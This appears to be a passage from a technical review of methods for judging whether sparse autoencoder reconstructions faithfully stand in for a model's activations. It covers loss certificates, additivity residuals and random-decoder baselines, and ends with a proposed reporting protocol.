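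All these tests use fixed texts, but when a language model writes, its mistakes affect its later inputs. A test of generated text has both models continue the same prompt, always choosing the most likely token, and counts the tokens before the first difference. If the models have a 98% chance of agreeing on each token, independently of the other tokens, a 50-token continuation matches completely only 36% of the time. At the 67% agreement of the layer 30 splice, even ten tokens would match only 2% of the time. Real agreement could be higher, because models tend to be more confident about their own text than about web pages. Exact matching is also strict, since a harmless synonym counts as a failure.

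Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, evaluate the language a model produces as well as its cross-entropy. They replace an MLP with a Mixture of Decoders, which computes

output = (Cᵀa) ∗ (Dᵀz)

A Mixture of Decoders combines a sparse vector that has only K active units with a dense vector like the hidden values of an ordinary MLP. It multiplies each vector by a learned matrix, then multiplies the two results entry by entry. Each active unit therefore applies a whole linear transformation to the dense vector, whereas an active feature in a transcoder adds a multiple of one fixed direction. In four language models with up to three billion parameters, Mixtures of Decoders preserved cross-entropy better than transcoders did at every sparsity level, and reducing K did little extra harm.

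The Mixture of Decoders gives a less complete explanation. In GPT-2, the same 32 active units can produce very different outputs depending on the vector z, which has 3,072 entries. A comparison at equal K therefore favors the Mixture of Decoders on faithfulness, because its active units leave more of the computation unexplained.

### An absolute score for explanations

In Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, the complexity of an explanation is part of the problem. They study methods that explain an image classifier by listing a few concepts for each class, with an importance for each concept. If the explanation is faithful, a reader should be able to work out the model's output from it with simple arithmetic. Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), does that arithmetic:

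score for a class = sum over its concepts of (importance × strength in the image)

It then compares the results with the model's own output using two measures. The first is the average absolute difference between the class scores. The second is half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, which is the share of probability that would have to move to make the two outputs equal. In the Australia example, that share is 0.10 for splice A and 0.35 for splice B. Its main advantage over KL and cross-entropy is that it always lies between 0 and 1. Kumar and Ahuja accept KL and cross-entropy for comparing SAEs, but argue that they can't establish how faithful any one SAE is.

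On a ResNet-50 image classifier with 101 classes, the SAE explanation chose the same top class as the model for 99.2% of images. Its probability error was 0.195, so it assigned about a fifth of the probability to different classes than the model did. This was still the best result of the seven methods compared on that classifier. The SAE was small, with 505 features and five active at once, so larger dictionaries might do better.

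Score error and probability error can rank models differently because class scores have no common scale across models. On another classifier, VGG11, the SAE's average score error was lower than on ResNet-50 (0.47 compared with 1.04), but its probability error was much higher, at 0.567.

Kumar and Ahuja tested SURF by building a perfect explanation from the classifier's own final weights and then replacing its importances with random numbers. SURF's probability error rose from 0 to 0.862. An older measure, which rebuilds the activation and runs the original final layer on it, still gave a perfect score because it never uses the importances. Splicing an SAE into a model can likewise show that the dictionary preserves the information the model needs, but not that a researcher has correctly identified which features mattered.

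With random importances, the top class still matched 97.5% of the time, so some of the 0.862 error may come from a wrong scale. The random importances were all below 1, which could make the probabilities much too even without changing which class came first. A wrong scale could also explain part of the SAE's error of 0.195, and fitting a single multiplier to the scores before comparing them would show how much.

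SURF applies only to the final layer, where the model's computation is linear. If the splice is in the middle of the network, a weighted sum can't reproduce what the remaining layers do.

### A certificate for the original model's loss

*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* uses a spliced model to compute an upper limit on the original model's average loss over all text of the same kind as the test sample. Measuring the original model directly would give a tighter limit, but that limit would not involve the SAE. The limit computed through the SAE is low only if the spliced model predicts reasonably well and its loss is close to the original's.

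The calculation has six steps:

1. Mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. This caps the cost of a confident mistake. For Llama-3-8B, the distance between the best and worst possible loss, Δ, becomes 16.97 bits.
2. Run the SAE on calibration text and collect every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest. This is the feature pool.
3. On new text, measure the average loss of a spliced model that may use only features from the pool. This is the proxy risk.
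4. For each passage, take the absolute difference between the original model's loss and the loss with the unrestricted SAE. The average is the reconstruction-loss gap.
5. Find the share of new inputs that need a feature outside the pool, and multiply it by Δ, as if the missing feature did the greatest possible damage every time.
6. Add a margin in case the sample was unusually easy.

With N test passages and a 5% chance of error (δ = 0.05), the margin in the last step is

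2Δ√(ln(3/δ) / 2N) + Δ√(ln(6/δ) / 2N)

For a splice at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B and 10,000 passages of 32 tokens, the terms are:

| Term | Bits |
|---|---|
| Proxy risk | 6.206 |
| Reconstruction-loss gap | 0.915 |
| Feature-pool mismatch (0.29% of inputs) | 0.049 |
| Sampling terms | 0.748 |
| Upper limit | 7.92 |

The sum is a valid upper bound because the original model's loss on a passage can't exceed the spliced model's loss plus the difference between the two losses. The mismatch term covers inputs where the restricted and unrestricted SAEs may give different reconstructions.

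A limit is non-vacuous if it is below 16.97 bits, the loss a model would get by giving every token the same probability. The limit for the layer 30 splice is 7.92 bits, well below this threshold. A stricter version that allows for every possible feature pool of the same size gives a limit of 13.74 bits, which is also non-vacuous.

Passing is a weak result, though. If a splice raises the loss on every passage by g bits, the sum counts g twice, once in the proxy risk and once in the gap. Without the other two terms, the limit is the original loss plus 2g. Llama's original loss was 5.29 bits, so a splice could raise it by up to 5.8 bits and still pass. The layer 20 splice passed, although its top token matched the original model's only 36% of the time. At layer 16, where the top tokens matched 18% of the time, the splice would miss the threshold by less than 0.1 bit given unlimited test text.

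If a splice lowers the loss on every passage by g, the proxy risk falls by g and the gap rises by g, so these changes cancel. The certificate therefore can't detect the kind of unfaithful improvement that raises loss recovered above 1.

The test can also reject a splice whose behavior has hardly changed. When the researchers removed every feature that occurred fewer than 50 times in the calibration text, the proxy risk rose by only 0.0001 bits. But 88.5% of test inputs had used at least one of the removed features, and the limit rose to 22.9 bits. The individual terms are more informative than the pass mark because they show whether the SAE damages the model's predictions or the calibration text was too short. With an eighth as much calibration text, for example, the mismatch rose from 0.29% to 24.7%, while the proxy risk and the gap stayed nearly the same.

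### Whether feature effects add up

Researchers often study features separately, then combine them in a circuit or a steering vector. This works only if the joint effect is predictable from the separate ones. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) test this in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* with a measure they call the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR).

For each prompt, they take the 16 most active features and remove random subsets of them from the original activation, keeping the reconstruction error. After each removal, they record a behavior, such as how strongly the model prefers the right verb to the wrong one. They then fit the best additive prediction:

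predicted behavior = constant + sum of the effects of the features that remain

SAR is the share of the behavior's variance that the best additive prediction leaves unexplained. Suppose a model has two features, and the behavior scores 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. The best additive prediction gives −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75, so each prediction is off by 0.25 and the mean squared error is 0.0625. The four scores have a variance of 1.1875, so SAR is 0.0625 / 1.1875, or about 0.05.

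Ma and colleagues fit the prediction on 256 subsets and tested it on another 128. Across six behaviors in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the median SAR was between 0.015 and 0.082, so adding up the features' separate effects explained more than 90% of the variation in a typical prompt. Including a term for each pair of features raised the average rank correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.978 to 0.996.

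Steering was much less predictable. In tests that added combinations of 16 published steering features to Llama 3.1 8B and measured accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam, SAR was 0.64. Adding pair terms lowered it to 0.39. The effect of each steering feature alone was therefore a poor guide to the effect of several together.

To see whether reconstruction quality predicts any of this, Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same layer of Gemma 3 1B. They used two measures of how badly the additive prediction can mislead a researcher. Sign error is the share of subsets for which it is wrong about whether the behavior score is higher or lower than with all the features present. Selection regret is how far the subset it ranks highest falls short of the best one. These are the rank correlations over 1,800 measurements per behavior:

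| Behavior | FVU and sign error | SAR and sign error | FVU and regret | SAR and regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a name | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.11 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Indirect-object identification | −0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

This test favors SAR over FVU. The same fitted prediction produces both SAR and the two error measures. FVU measures the size of the reconstruction error, which every intervention in the test leaves in place, so there was little reason to expect it to predict those measures. The result is good evidence that accurate reconstruction doesn't make feature effects additive, but not that FVU fails to predict the damage from discarding the reconstruction error.

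SAR is comparable only between tests that use the same number of features at the same layer. In Gemma 3 1B, the median SAR for one behavior rose from 0.046 with six features to 0.087 with 20. SAR also tends to fall toward the end of a network, where fewer layers remain to make features interact. In GPT-2 small, SAR for copying a name fell from 0.298 at layer 4 to 0.013 at layer 10. If everything after the splice were linear, SAR would be zero for any dictionary, even a poor one.

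### Whether the features are the model's own

Even perfect agreement between the original and spliced models wouldn't show that the model computes with the dictionary's features. An exact reconstruction leaves the output unchanged, whichever features produced it. For example, comparing outputs alone can't distinguish a dictionary that reconstructs the activation (1, 1) as the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1) from one that uses a single feature along (1, 1).

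Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the true features. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 features present in each, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and L0. In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the true features, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (which train nested dictionaries of different sizes) found only 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features found were among the most common.

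When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three recovered almost none, though they explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit on each input, which allows fewer alternative solutions.

The artificial data may be harder than real activations, because 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions overlap much more than they would at the same ratio in thousands of dimensions. With only 50 features in 100 dimensions, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a BatchTopK SAE recovered all of them at the correct L0. An explained variance of 71% is also low compared with many SAEs for real models. Still, the experiment shows that a moderately good reconstruction doesn't prove an SAE has found the right features.

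For real models, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues propose three baselines that limit what an SAE can learn:

- In the frozen decoder, every feature direction is random and never changes.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, the directions that determine when features activate are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

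They trained these baselines and ordinary SAEs on the same 500 million tokens of text, mainly using layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The baselines came close to the ordinary SAEs on every test:

| Test | Baselines | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

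If a dictionary of nearly random directions can get these scores, the scores are weak evidence that an ordinary SAE has found the model's own features. The fully frozen decoder is a cleaner control than the soft-frozen one, whose directions can still learn a lot during training. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction it learns. That is large in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

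Two other experiments suggest that learned directions matter. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, randomly reassigning feature values to other features in the dictionary greatly increased the reconstruction-loss gap in all three models. The researchers note that a dictionary with no meaningful features could show such an increase too, because any trained decoder depends on receiving the right values.

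In the second, more specific experiment, Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 selected feature contributions into random combinations that had the same sum and covered the same subspace. The original SAE features had a lower median SAR in all 18 combinations of model and behavior. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral, the median was 0.022 for the SAE features and 0.120 for the rotated combinations. SAE features therefore divide up the model's behavior more simply than arbitrary directions in the same subspace. This is some evidence that they are closer to the units the model uses, though a simple description can still be the wrong one. Calculating SAR for a frozen-decoder baseline would show how much of the advantage comes from learning the directions.

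### A reporting protocol

The following protocol is the author's own synthesis of these measures, not a published standard. A paper that uses reconstructions to make claims about a model's behavior would report:

1. The exact splice, including the layer, the component, the tokens, any pooling and whether the reconstruction error stays in the activation. With several splices, it would also state whether later SAEs receive clean or altered inputs.
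2. The original, spliced and zero-ablated losses as separate numbers, so that readers can calculate delta loss and loss recovered themselves. The compute-equivalent score is a useful addition where a scaling curve exists.
3. KL divergence per token, with the average and the worst 1% of tokens, alongside agreement on the top token and the share of probability that moved.
4. The same output measures for random noise and covariance-matched noise of the same length as the SAE's error.
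5. Accuracy on tasks outside the SAE's training data, next to the original model's accuracy and the score for guessing, with the share of identical answers. At least one task should test the particular behavior that the researchers want to explain.
6. A test in which the spliced model's outputs affect its later inputs, such as the number of generated tokens before the first difference, or task success over complete rollouts for a robot policy.
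7. For claims about particular features, the effect of removing them from the original activation with the error kept. Claims about groups of features also need SAR, with the number of features and the layer stated.
8. The results of the feature tests for a frozen-decoder baseline with the same dictionary size and sparsity.

Not every project needs the whole list. Steering a model only by adding feature directions never discards the reconstruction error, so the second to sixth items matter less than the last two. A project that runs a model on reconstructions but makes no claims about individual features can skip the last two. Explaining why the original model behaved as it did requires evidence from both groups.
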